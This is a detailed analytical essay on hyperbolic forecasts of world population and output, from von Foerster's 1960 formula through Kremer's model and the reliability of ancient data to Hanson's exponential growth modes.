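Johansen and Sornette list the years in which world population passed each billion up to 1999. The later figures in the table come from *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (Hüsler and Sornette, 2011) for 2010, *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) for 2020, and TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). Sources differ by a few percent for the same year, too little to matter here. The formula's values are for the middle of each year.

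| Year | Recorded (billions) | 1960 formula (billions) | Formula compared with record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 6% below |
| 1974 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 11% below |
| 1987 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 6% below |
| 1999 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 13% above |
| 2010 | 6.8 | 11.2 | 65% above |
| 2020 | 7.8 | 28.6 | 3.7 times |
| 2026 | 8.3 | 480 | 58 times |

For more than thirty years, the world had more people than the formula predicted. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the singularity. Population fell below the prediction at about that time, and the gap then grew quickly. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that under the formula, population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

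The forecast's failure shows up much earlier in growth rates than in population totals. According to the table, population grew by about 2.1% a year between 1960 and 1974, compared with 1.7% under the formula. The figures were 1.7% and 2.2% from 1974 to 1987, and 1.5% and 3.0% from 1987 to 1999. Growth was already slowing in the 1970s, when it should have been speeding up according to the formula. But population had earlier risen above the forecast, and this lead hid the slowdown for about twenty years. In 1990, the totals alone would still have made the forecast look successful.

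### The trade-off between date and exponent

On a hyperbola, the growth rate at any moment is 1/B divided by the time left. If 1/B and the time left both rise by a fifth, the growth rate at that moment stays the same. A later singularity with a smaller B can therefore look almost identical to an earlier one with a larger B.

To see how close the match is, take three hyperbolas with singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050, and make each pass through two recorded values, 1 billion in 1804 and 3 billion in 1960. These two values determine the power, and the curve then gives a population for every other year (in billions):

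| Singularity date | Power (1/B) | Year 0 | 1927 | 1999 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 2.09 | 6.4 | 18.6 |
| 2040 | 1.02 | 0.11 | 2.11 | 5.9 | 12.3 |
| 2050 | 1.09 | 0.10 | 2.13 | 5.6 | 10.0 |
| Recorded | | 0.3 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 7.8 |

In 1927 the three curves differ by only 2%, far less than the error in any world census. The curve for 2040 is within 2% of the recorded population in 1999, 39 years after the last value used to fit it, but it is 57% too high by 2020. So even a long run of good forecasts is weak evidence for a singularity date.

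Ancient estimates could in principle distinguish the three curves, which differ by about 30% in year 0. The 1960 fit used such estimates, which is why the error on its power is so small. But its formula gives about 95 million people for year 0, while Johansen and Sornette quote an estimate of about 300 million. The margin of ±5.5 years allows for scatter around the curve, but not for ancient estimates that are all wrong in the same direction.

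### A straight line on a log-log plot

Johansen and Sornette first fixed the date, then plotted the logarithm of population against the logarithm of the time left until it. On such a plot, a hyperbola with that date is a straight line with steepness 1/B. Of the three dates they tried for population, the later ones matched recent centuries better and early centuries worse.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, reports that Johansen and Sornette found powers of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 for population, for the dates 2030, 2040 and 2050. In Johansen and Sornette's own table, those numbers belong to a world stock-market index, and the dates are 2040, 2050 and evidently 2060 (the table prints 2050 twice). The table has no row for population. The numbers still illustrate the trade-off between the date and the power, since moving the date twenty years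 later raises the power by 30%. The other five stock indices in the table follow the same pattern.

A straight line on this kind of plot is weaker evidence for a hyperbola than it looks. The horizontal axis depends on the singularity date, so an analyst who tries several dates is adjusting the axis until the data look straight. With a date far enough in the future, even exponential growth looks straight. If the singularity is 2,000 years away, forty years of data cover only 2% of the time left, and over such a short period the logarithm of the time left changes almost linearly with the date. The plot is then practically an ordinary log plot, on which exponential growth is a straight line.

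The points are also less independent than they appear. Johansen and Sornette mention that statisticians produced all the population figures for past centuries with some kind of regression model, so the figures have correlated errors and are smooth partly because of the model. Finally, the singularity lies infinitely far along the axis, because the logarithm of the time left falls without limit as that time approaches zero. The data therefore cover only a finite part of the line, however straight it is.

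### Dependence on the years fitted

Hüsler and Sornette fitted hyperbolas and exponentials to both population and the carbon dioxide content of the atmosphere. Their singularity dates depend heavily on which years they used:

| Record | Years fitted | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1850–1965 | 1988 |
| Population | 1970–2008 | 3939 |
| Carbon dioxide | 1850–1954 | 2304 |
| Carbon dioxide | 1959–2009 | 2132 |
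| Carbon dioxide | 1850–2009 | 2129 |

The first population fit has a B of about 2 and is clearly better than an exponential, but its singularity was 23 years in the past when the paper was published. The second fit is no better than an exponential, so the paper sensibly favors the simpler exponential.

The singularity date of 3939 has almost nothing to do with hyperbolic growth. Both formulas include an adjustable constant that lets them approximate a straight line on an ordinary scale. With the fitted values, the number of people added each year rises by only about 2.5% between 1970 and 2008 under either formula. Population was growing by a nearly fixed number of people a year, so its percentage growth rate was falling, yet the fit still produced a singularity date.

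The carbon dioxide dates agree better, but the evidence for a singularity is weak. Within each of the two shorter periods, the exponential fits almost as well as the hyperbola. Hüsler and Sornette call the hyperbola "the clear winner" over the whole period, where its squared errors are 12% smaller. But that record combines measurements of air trapped in ice with direct measurements of the atmosphere, and they concede that the differing sources don't fully justify fitting it as one series. Two exponentials with a breakpoint in the 1950s might fit as well.

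Johansen and Sornette ran a similar test on population, using a more elaborate formula that adds a wave whose cycles shorten towards the singularity. The formula has seven adjustable numbers, which they fitted to between 15 and 19 data points. Data up to 1970 gave a singularity in 2034, data up to 1980 or 1990 gave 2043, data up to 1998 gave 2056, and adding a value for October 1999 gave 2062. The date receded almost as fast as time passed, from 64 years ahead of the data in the first case to 62 years ahead in the last. Johansen and Sornette nevertheless summarised the results as 2052 ± 10 and considered the date rather well constrained.

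Leaving out the oldest values moved the forecast date by only a few years, whereas the oldest values have a large effect on cubics fitted on a log scale. The difference is probably because the 1960 fit used the raw numbers, in which recent values dominate.

A small stated error doesn't make a singularity date reliable. Bellina and colleagues fitted a hyperbola with B fixed at 1 to population from 1000 to 2020, made it pass exactly through the 2020 figure, and got a singularity date of 2084 ± 0.6 years. Yakovenko used the same kind of hyperbola for 1700 to 2000 and got 2030. The ±0.6 is the uncertainty in the date if the formula is right, but the formula overestimates current growth. Bellina and colleagues calculate that it adds about 120 million people a year at today's population, while the actual increase is about 75 million. They also say that reliable estimates of a singularity date are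 almost impossible. If population grows in yearly steps instead of continuously, they add, the singularity disappears, because a finite population gains only a finite number of people each year.

### Smoothing the singularity away

By 2000 the slowdown was obvious, and a few physicists looked for a formula that covered both the acceleration and its end. Yakovenko plotted one over population. From 1800 to 2000 the line is nearly straight, as it should be for a hyperbola with B = 1, and would reach zero in 2030 if extended. After 2000 the data bend away from it.

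To follow the bend, Yakovenko borrowed a technique that physicists use in quantum theory to keep two curves from crossing. Near the present, the resulting formula is approximately

1/N = √((2030 − t)² + 32²) / (2.63 × 10¹¹)

In years far from 2030, the 32² term has little effect, and the curve is nearly an ordinary hyperbola. Close to 2030, the term keeps the square root from falling below 32, so population peaks at 2.63 × 10¹¹ / 32, or about 8.2 billion. The curve fits the data well from 1700 to 2023. For 2023 it gives about 8.0 billion, compared with the World Bank figure of 8.06 billion.

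The formula has no terms for births or deaths. It depends on time only through the squared distance from 2030, so the population curve is symmetrical around that year, with 5.8 billion people in both 1998 and 2062. TechSpot's figure of 8.3 billion for October 2026 is already above the predicted peak of 8.23 billion. This alone doesn't refute the forecast, because Yakovenko used World Bank data, which run slightly lower than the UN's. But for the forecast to hold, growth would have to stop almost at once.

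The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier smoothed the yearly increase in population instead of population itself. In his version, population levels off and never declines. Yakovenko rejects this because the yearly increase would have to peak at the singularity date of 2030, but it has already peaked and started to fall. This objection depends partly on the square-root formula. Yakovenko explains that the formula fits only if the hyperbola passes slightly below the data, which makes the singularity date as early as 2030.

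Yakovenko argues that growth slowed because the growth time, which is one divided by the growth rate, can't shrink much below a human lifespan. In the smoothed curve, the growth time reaches its minimum of about 64 years in 1998, when the population grows by 1.6% a year. But by Johansen and Sornette's figures, growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1970, a growth time of 48 years. The smoothed curve matches the population totals but puts the fastest growth almost three decades too late, so it explains the slowdown poorly.

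Johansen and Sornette had interpreted the slowdown as support for their own forecast. They argued that friction and the finite size of the earth smooth out any real singularity, and that growth peaked about 80 years before their predicted singularity, a gap of only 4% of the two thousand years they studied. This may be a reasonable way to think about singularities in physics, but it is too weak a test of a forecast, because faster and slower growth would both count in the forecast's favour.

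### Falling fertility

The world population's growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate. As Gibbs recounts, medicine, sanitation and better food supplies cut death rates in much of the world in the middle of the twentieth century, while birth rates stayed high. This accelerated growth, but death rates can't fall below zero, so they couldn't keep accelerating it forever. Once they stopped falling, only a rising birth rate could have kept growth speeding up.

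Birth rates fell instead. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and have a little over two today. Demographers call this pattern, in which deaths fall first and births follow, the demographic transition. Their usual explanations for the fall in births include better survival of children, schooling for girls, contraception and the move to cities. Families shrank to about the size that the 1960 article had recommended, mostly without a "peoplo-stat", although some governments pressed people to have fewer children.

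Biology alone was enough to rule out the last years of the forecast. The formula gives population growth of 6% a year in 2010, 15% in 2020 and 25% towards the end of 2022. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the world's people, so growth would be roughly 25% if they all had a baby every year and nobody died. A reader in 1960 could have worked this out, but could not have deduced from it that growth would start to slow within about a decade, because that depended on how many children people would want.

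Exponential extrapolation is not necessarily cautious either. In 2011, Hüsler and Sornette saw that population growth had been nearly steady at about 1% a year for a decade and concluded that it might be settling into exponential growth. They calculated that at that rate there would be more than 13 billion people in 2079. Yakovenko reports that the UN's 2024 projections have population peaking at a little over 10 billion in the mid-2080s.

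The UN builds its projections from births and deaths by age and country, details that total population doesn't show. Age matters because the large generations born when fertility was higher are still having children, so population can keep growing for decades after the average family has become too small to replace itself.

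## Kremer's population series and the quality of ancient data

The 1960 article explained accelerating population growth by supposing that people form coalitions against nature, which was more a metaphor than an economic theory. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a theory in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) and tested it on population figures going back a million years. Much of the later debate has been about those figures, because most of those before 1500 are guesses.

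### More people, more ideas, more food

Kremer combined two older ideas. Thomas Malthus held that the available technology limits the size of the population, and Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon held that more people means more inventors.

Suppose total output is A·P^α, where P is population, A is the level of technology, and the amount of land is fixed. The power α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the last. Income per person is then A·P^(α−1), which falls as population rises. On Malthus's assumption, population grows when income is above some basic level and shrinks when it is below, so income stays at that level. Holding income there makes population proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is two-thirds, population is proportional to the cube of A, so doubling the level of technology supports eight times as many people.

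An invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something useful, technology grows at the rate g·P, where g is research productivity per person. Putting the two halves together gives

growth rate of population = g/(1−α) · P

This is the growth equation with B = 1, so it has a singularity date. Kremer avoids the singularity by dropping the assumption that population adjusts instantly. When technology improves faster than population can grow, income rises, and richer people eventually have fewer children.

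B doesn't have to be exactly 1. Kremer also considers a more general rule for research, due to Charles Jones, in which technology grows by g·P^ψ·A^φ a year. Here φ is positive if existing technology makes new ideas easier to find and negative if it makes them harder. The exponent becomes

B = ψ − (1−α)(1−φ)

With ψ = 1 and α = 2/3, B is 1 when φ is 1, and 2/3 when φ is 0. It falls to zero when φ is −2, and growth is then exponential. So the theory predicts hyperbolic growth only if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.

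### The regression

Kremer took 37 intervals between one million BC and 1990 and regressed the growth rate in each on the population at its start. With growth in percent a year and population in billions, the result was

growth = −0.002 + 0.524 × population

The standard error on the slope was 0.026, and the line accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Using only data after 200 BC gave a slope of 0.537, and weighting longer intervals more heavily gave 0.504. When Kremer estimated the exponent from the data instead of fixing it, his estimates of B ranged from 0.91 to 1.43, which he said to treat with caution. At a slope of 0.524, the 1990 population of 5.3 billion would have become infinite about 36 years later, in 2026, the same year von Foerster had projected.

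The fit is less uniform than the 92% suggests. The table compares growth rates from Kremer's data with 0.524 times the population, omitting the tiny constant.

| Interval starting | Population (millions) | Growth in the data (% a year) | Growth from the slope (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069 | 0.004 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.139 | 0.026 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 | 0.089 |
| 400 | 190 | 0.026 | 0.100 |
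| 1000 | 265 | 0.189 | 0.139 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.249 | 0.223 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.575 | 0.472 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.015 | 1.582 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.810 | 2.332 |

In 4000 BC the recorded growth rate is 19 times the rate the slope implies. This hardly affects the fit, because the difference is less than a tenth of a percentage point, while modern growth rates reach 2%. The ancient observations also have little leverage, because the horizontal axis is population, not time, and they are clustered near zero. Each has a leverage of about 0.04, compared with 0.32 for the interval starting in 1980. The eight intervals from 1900 onwards account for three-quarters of the variation in population that determines the slope.

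Kremer saw this partly as a strength. He argued that the proportional errors in ancient population may be huge, but the growth rates were certainly tiny, so the absolute errors are small. He also ran the regression on three other published series. One, by the ecologist Edward Deevey, estimates the population in 4000 BC at 86.5 million instead of 7 million and gives a slope of 0.522. The slope is therefore very robust to errors in ancient data. But if a twelvefold disagreement about the population in 4000 BC makes no difference to the slope, the slope is also weak evidence about growth at that time.

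The errors are also correlated. The Durbin–Watson statistic is near 2 when neighbouring errors are unrelated, but it is 1.10 and 0.84 in Kremer's two regressions on the full sample. He suggests that the correlation may reflect a break around 200 BC.

### Regions cut off by rising seas

Kremer's second test relies much less on population estimates. At the end of the ice age, around 10,000 BC, melting ice flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If people were spread evenly over the land, the larger regions started with more inventors and should have developed technology faster.

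By 1500, the five regions ranked in the predicted order of technology. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers. Tasmania came fourth. Its people lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and bone needles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. Flinders Island came last, as its people had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to population, the chance of this order would be 1 in 120.

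He then chose the strength of the effect so that the model matched the Old World's population density in 1500, and checked the other regions:

| Region | Land (million km²) | Estimated people per km², 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model gets Australia and Tasmania about right but predicts less than a sixth of the estimated density for the Americas. It also needs a slope of 3.35, more than six times the slope in the regression. Kremer mentions several possible reasons, including that the population estimate for 10,000 BC is too low, but he accepts that the simple model may be wrong.

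The order of the regions is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on guesses about ancient population. But there are only five regions, and they differ in more than size. In *Population and Technology*, Birchenall (2007) argues that Eurasia also had better plants and animals to domesticate, and that sub-Saharan Africa would be a fairer comparison for the Americas. By his account, Africa had more people and faster population growth, yet the Americas had larger cities before 1500. Teotihuacán in Mexico was among the ten largest cities in the world in 400 CE.

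For the time before farming, Birchenall infers Africa's larger population from the greater genetic diversity of Africans. That evidence is shaky because genetic diversity reflects which groups left descendants as well as how many people were alive.

### Where the ancient figures come from

For the years from 10,000 BC to 1900, Kremer mostly used Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. He and Jones were open about their methods and acknowledged that they had occasionally guessed, writing that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often."

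The economic historian Timothy Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, worked out how McEvedy and Jones probably got their numbers. Working backwards from a country's first census can be a sound method if there are records of births and deaths, which historians of England used to get from the census of 1841 back to 1541. Most countries have no such records, and McEvedy and Jones apparently chose round growth figures instead. In their estimates, England gains exactly 750,000 people between 1600 and 1650, and another 750,000 by 1700. They gave 35% of countries the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. In other cases they judged what sort of economy a place had and how many people it could feed, so anyone who uses their estimates to study economic growth is partly studying their opinions about it.

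The figures for the remote past are less reliable. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* (2020) traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to "a single speculative paragraph" in a much older book. The estimates for 4000, 3000, 2000 and 1000 BC are 7, 14, 27 and 50 million, which roughly double every thousand years. A regression treats these as separate observations, but they may all reflect a single assumption about growth. For still earlier times, McEvedy and Jones relied partly on the population density of modern gorillas, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (Newberry 2023).

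Kremer's figures for years before 10,000 BC come from Deevey, who assumed that the inhabited area and the number of people per square kilometre both kept increasing. Birchenall points out that these assumptions produce accelerating growth by construction.

Kremer noted that random errors in the population estimates work against his hypothesis that larger populations grow faster. If an estimate is too low, growth after it looks too fast, and so a small population appears to cause rapid growth. He added that filling gaps with an exponential curve would also work against the hypothesis, because that keeps the growth rate constant while population rises. Both points are right, but historians can also choose the estimates on either side of a gap to fit a curve, and neither point covers that.

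McEvedy and Jones did this for the year 1. Guinnane quotes their explanation that their low figure "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone expected. Other scholars prefer higher figures. The table *Historical Estimates of World Population* gives a range of 170 to 400 million for that year, with McEvedy and Jones at the bottom. Keeping their other figures, 4 million for 10,000 BC and 425 million for 1500, one can see what this choice does to growth:

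| Population in AD 1 (millions) | Growth, 10,000 BC to AD 1 (% a year) | Growth, AD 1 to 1500 (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 170 (McEvedy and Jones) | 0.037 | 0.061 |
| 231 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| 300 (UN, 1999) | 0.043 | 0.023 |
| 400 (highest estimate) | 0.046 | 0.004 |

Population growth sped up between the two periods only if fewer than about 231 million people were alive in AD 1. The demographer Jean-Noël Biraben estimated 255 million and the demographer John Durand estimated 270 to 330 million, so by either estimate growth slowed down.

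Joining different series can also make growth appear to accelerate. A chart of the lowest published estimates shows world population surging from 100 million to 162 million in a century around 500 BC. Collins found in *World population 500BC* that the 162 million figure is Biraben's, while the estimates around it come from McEvedy and Jones. When the two sources are separated, the surge becomes a gentle rise.

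Agreement between sources is weak evidence that they are accurate, because they copy one another. Newberry found that the population figures in HYDE, a widely used database of the global environment, are nearly identical to McEvedy and Jones's for the period before the mid-twentieth century, and that McEvedy and Jones relied on work from decades earlier. Biraben said of his own estimates that "we drew a curve through these figures and extended it into the past." Even the apparent consensus on the centuries after 1650 owes much to one man, Walter Willcox. According to Caldwell and Schindlmayr's *Historical Population Estimates* (2002), Willcox was particularly keen to show that population had grown in the seventeenth century, as evidence of the worldwide effect of European expansion.

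### Plotting one over population

Ron Nielsen plots reciprocals, which turns a hyperbola with B = 1 into a straight line, and thinks this makes the historical record clear. *Puzzling properties of the historical growth rate of income per capita explained* (Nielsen, 2016) gives the hyperbola as S = 1/(a − kt), so its reciprocal, a − kt, falls by k each year.

The slope of this line gives the speed at which one over population falls, which equals the growth rate divided by the population. That ratio is constant in Kremer's model, so the two methods estimate the same number. Nielsen's fit to world population since AD 1 gives k = 0.0043 per billion people per year, and Kremer's slope, written as a fraction instead of a percentage, is 0.0052. Nielsen's population line reaches zero in about 2044. His similar line for world output reaches zero in 1979, 37 years before the paper appeared.

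The plot can test claims about a sudden take-off, because if the growth rate jumped sevenfold while population stayed about the same, the line would become seven times steeper. Nielsen finds no such kink around 1750 and concludes that the Industrial Revolution had no effect on the path of growth. Kremer's figures partly support this. From 1500 to 1990, growth divided by population mostly stays between 0.3 and 0.7 percent per billion, with no jump in the eighteenth century. The exception is 1600 to 1650, when war in Europe and the fall of the Ming dynasty left world population unchanged.

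Before then, the plot is much less reliable because it shows the reciprocal of population, which is large when population is small. A small percentage error in population causes about the same percentage error in the reciprocal, and therefore a large absolute error on the plot. The ranges below come from the same table of estimates and, for the later years, from the U.S. Census Bureau.

| Year | Published estimates (millions) | One over population (per billion) |
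|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 1 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 |
| AD 1 | 170 to 400 | 2.5 to 5.9 |
| 1800 | 813 to 1,125 | 0.89 to 1.23 |
| 1950 | 2,400 to 2,558 | 0.39 to 0.42 |

Between 1800 and the date when population becomes infinite, the reciprocal of population falls by at most 1.23, while estimates for AD 1 alone differ by 3.4. An ordinary least-squares fit to the reciprocals would therefore depend mostly on the oldest and least reliable figures, whereas a fit to the raw numbers depends mostly on the most recent ones. If the percentage errors are about the same size throughout, weighting each squared error by the square of the population corrects this. The observation for 1950 would then count about 220 times as much as the one for AD 1.

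Nielsen's line implies about 115 million people in AD 1, fewer than any of the published estimates. He explains the difference by proposing that population followed a faster hyperbola until about 500 BC and a slower one from about AD 500. This may be true, but it adds a thousand-year break to an account that was supposed to avoid separate stages of growth. It also makes the data easier to fit, since two hyperbolas with a gap between them have more adjustable parameters than a single hyperbola.

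This plot also tests only for B = 1. If B were 0.5, the reciprocal of population would follow a curve, and the reciprocal of its square root would follow a straight line. Nielsen (2017), in *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research*, argues that such simple curves point to a simple mechanism. That doesn't follow, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same curve.

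### Leaving out the industrial era

Everyone agrees that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but according to Kremer's theory it had already been speeding up for thousands of years. Only the earlier data can test this. The same unweighted regression, run on the 21 intervals of his table that end by 1500, gives a slope of 0.12 with a standard error of 0.11. Adding the sixteenth century raises the slope to 0.22, and adding everything up to 1800 raises it to 0.36.

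Kremer also looked at shorter samples. In the unweighted regressions, population stopped being a significant predictor for a while after the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, which he considered unsurprising in noisy data. When he gave longer intervals more weight, population was significant at every date after 4000 BC.

Garfinkel examined the question more closely, using the McEvedy and Jones figures from 10,000 BC onward and letting B vary. As he added later data, his estimate of B became significantly greater than zero only when the data reached about 1750, though it was significantly less than 1. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5.

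Weighting the intervals by length made B significantly positive for most of the period, as in Kremer's weighted regressions. But this result came mainly from one interval, 10,000 to 5000 BC, which covers the beginning of farming. Without it, B was again indistinguishable from zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel also compared an exponential with a hyperbola in which B was fixed at 1, and the exponential fitted better from 5000 BC until a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution.

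Birchenall similarly found that a hyperbola fitted to data up to 200 BC would have reached today's population by the year 1000, and that a fit to data up to 1500 showed no hyperbolic growth. He noted that three constant growth rates describe the whole record well: 0.0004% a year until 10,000 years ago, 0.05% until 300 years ago, and 0.7% since. Starting from Kremer's 125,000 people a million years ago, these rates give about 6.8 billion in 2007, very close to the actual population.

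Garfinkel put little trust in any of these fits, including his own, because he thought the data were too poor, so he looked for better evidence in archaeology. Researchers estimate regional populations from the number of bones, pieces of charcoal and other remains dated to each period, with corrections for remains that have decayed. Most of the resulting curves show a large, concentrated burst of growth, which the researchers often link to intensive farming. In many of them, population then stays flat or falls. Garfinkel read these patterns off published graphs without a statistical analysis. He also thought there was about a one-in-three chance that such data are useless for choosing between the two accounts.

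Garfinkel prefers the view that growth changed in a few separate transitions, most recently when industrial economies stopped depending on plants and animals for energy. One reason he gives is that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain, although China had roughly 30 times as many people. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Kremer's model describes the world as a whole and allows for chance in where changes happen. Garfinkel's statistical objection is stronger. If population had been constant until 1700 and had then grown by 2% a year, a regression on the full record would still give a B above zero. A positive B over the whole record is therefore consistent with either continuous acceleration or a single jump.

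The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in an exchange under Garfinkel's post, accepted that the data for AD 1 to 1500 are mostly unreliable, but he thought this removed only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. He argued that three exponentials have more adjustable parameters than one hyperbola, so they should fit somewhat better anyway. He added that growth since 1500, the period with the best data, has sped up over several centuries instead of jumping once. Garfinkel replied that a transition could take centuries, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas had given population a one-off boost during this period.

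### Above zero, or equal to one?

David Roodman objected to Garfinkel's choice of hypothesis. Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate was proportional to size, meaning B = 1. But any B above zero leads to a singularity, and Roodman's own estimate of B for world output was only about 0.55. Roodman wrote that rejecting B = 1 might show that Kremer was wrong but would not answer the question in the post's title.

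Garfinkel agreed that B > 0 was a more important hypothesis than B = 1, and that his document had confusingly switched between them. He had used B = 1 for the archaeological graphs because an exponential and a hyperbola with B = 1 look different enough to tell apart by eye. For the McEvedy and Jones figures, he had mostly tested B > 0. He also proposed, as a standard for the future, that the estimate of B from perfectly accurate data for 5000 BC to 1700 should not be significantly below 0.5.

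Given Roodman's distinction, an interval from −0.2 to 0.5 rules out the proportional growth of Kremer's simple model but not a singularity, because it includes values such as 0.3. Exponential growth and a gradual slowdown also remain possible. The failure to find a B above zero mostly reflects how little the data constrain B.

They also disagreed about which data should count. Garfinkel wanted to test Kremer's explanation of the Industrial Revolution, and the acceleration after 1700 can't be evidence for that explanation because it is what needs explaining. Someone who only wants to extrapolate has no reason to discard the years after 1700, which have the best data. Roodman replied that a theory and its mathematical model are hard to separate, and that the idea that more people produce more inventions came from economists studying modern growth. He still found it plausible that growth accelerates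 in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that the episodes are all in the past.

Holden Karnofsky, who had used the accelerating curve to argue that this could be the most important century in history, addressed the dispute in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. His best guess, of which he was far from confident, was that the past is a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with continuous acceleration. If better data showed separate stages instead, he thought his conclusions would still look about right but the case for them would be somewhat weaker. Growth would then have jumped at least once before, and it might jump again. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who expects growth to stay constant forever, but it doesn't support a date for the singularity, because one or two past jumps are very weak evidence of when the next will come.

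## Gross world product as a hyperbola or a series of exponentials

In the late 1990s, the economist Robin Hanson put numbers on the idea that growth has jumped before and might jump again. He used gross world product (GWP), the world's total annual economic output, instead of population, and described the record as a short series of exponentials, each far steeper than the one before. Roodman later described a similar record as a single hyperbola disturbed by random shocks. Both descriptions, if extended forwards, give growth in this century far beyond anything on record, but they imply different interpretations of the Industrial Revolution and of the steady growth since 1960.

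### How anyone knows the output of the ancient world

In 1998, the economic historian Brad DeLong published the first GWP series covering a million years. Estimates of output then went back only to 1820, so DeLong had to infer earlier incomes from population data. He noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world population grew about one percentage point a year faster for every extra $1,165 of income per person. He used this relationship to infer income per person from Kremer's population growth rates.

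Roodman doubts that a relationship from the period when people were escaping subsistence holds for the millennia when they were stuck in it. The relationship also matched poorly when it was later checked against estimates by the historian Angus Maddison. Maddison estimated that income per person fell from $467 in the year 1 to $453 in 1000, then rose to $566 by 1500. DeLong's method gives a large rise from $404 to $494 by 1000, then a small one to $512 by 1500. DeLong also quadrupled growth between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods, but made no such allowance for earlier centuries. The adjustment adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to modern growth.

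Roodman's own series combines McEvedy and Jones's population figures with Maddison's incomes. It starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, for a GWP of $1.6 billion. To fill the gaps before 1500, he assumed that income rises and falls with population. Average income therefore dips from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think Europeans who survived the Black Death became richer. Before 1500, the GWP record mostly repeats the population record, including its guesses.

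### Hanson's modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) uses 54 data points, most of them from DeLong. It replaces DeLong's oldest data with populations of about 10,000 in 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. The half-million figure is probably an arithmetic slip, since Roodman multiplied the inhabited area and population density given in its source and got 9.65 million.

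Hanson's simplest model is a sum of exponentials:

Y = c₁·2^(t/D₁) + c₂·2^(t/D₂) + c₃·2^(t/D₃) + ...

Each exponential term in the sum has a constant doubling time D and a starting size c. The fast terms start out tiny, so each adds little to the sum until it overtakes the slower ones. On a log scale, the sum looks like a few straight lines joined by bends. Four terms gave a good fit, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The 58-year term matches no obvious stage of history, and Hanson thought it only smoothed the bend between farming and industry.

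He preferred a model with three terms and adjustable bends, in which neighbouring terms x and y combine as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is the plain sum. A large a makes the switch abrupt, and an a near zero stretches it out.

| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
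| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

The fitted value of a is 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. Hanson attributes the difference to farmers and hunters competing for the same land, whereas industry and farming helped each other. The second switch is so gradual that its midpoint falls in 2020. The world economy has therefore never doubled in as little as 6.3 years, and when Hanson wrote, it was doubling about every 15 years.

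By his measure, the three-term model has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches its singularity in 2004. The comparison favours his model because it has eight adjustable parameters to the hyperbola's three, and he used no information criterion to penalise the extra five.

### From two transitions to a third

Hanson then asked what a further growth mode would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. As another example of a speed-up, he added the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years before humans appeared. The hunting mode grew about 150 times faster. Applying each of the three speed-ups to the industrial mode gives the next mode a doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, which he called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

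The forecast is much less precise than it looks. Suppose that each speed-up is a random draw and that the logarithms of the draws follow a bell curve. Given three past speed-ups this similar, there is a 95% probability that the next will be between roughly 40 and 800 times, for a doubling time of three days to two months. But one of the three involves the growth of brains, not of an economy. With only the two economic transitions, the same calculation gives a range from a slowdown to a speed-up of tens of thousands of times.

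The choice of model also matters. Under the four-term sum, which fits almost as closely, the next mode's doubling time could be from about 18 days to four years. The date of the next mode is even less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of world output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting only the doublings of the industrial term moves the date to 2067 or 2075. The abstract of a later version of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* seems right to say only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

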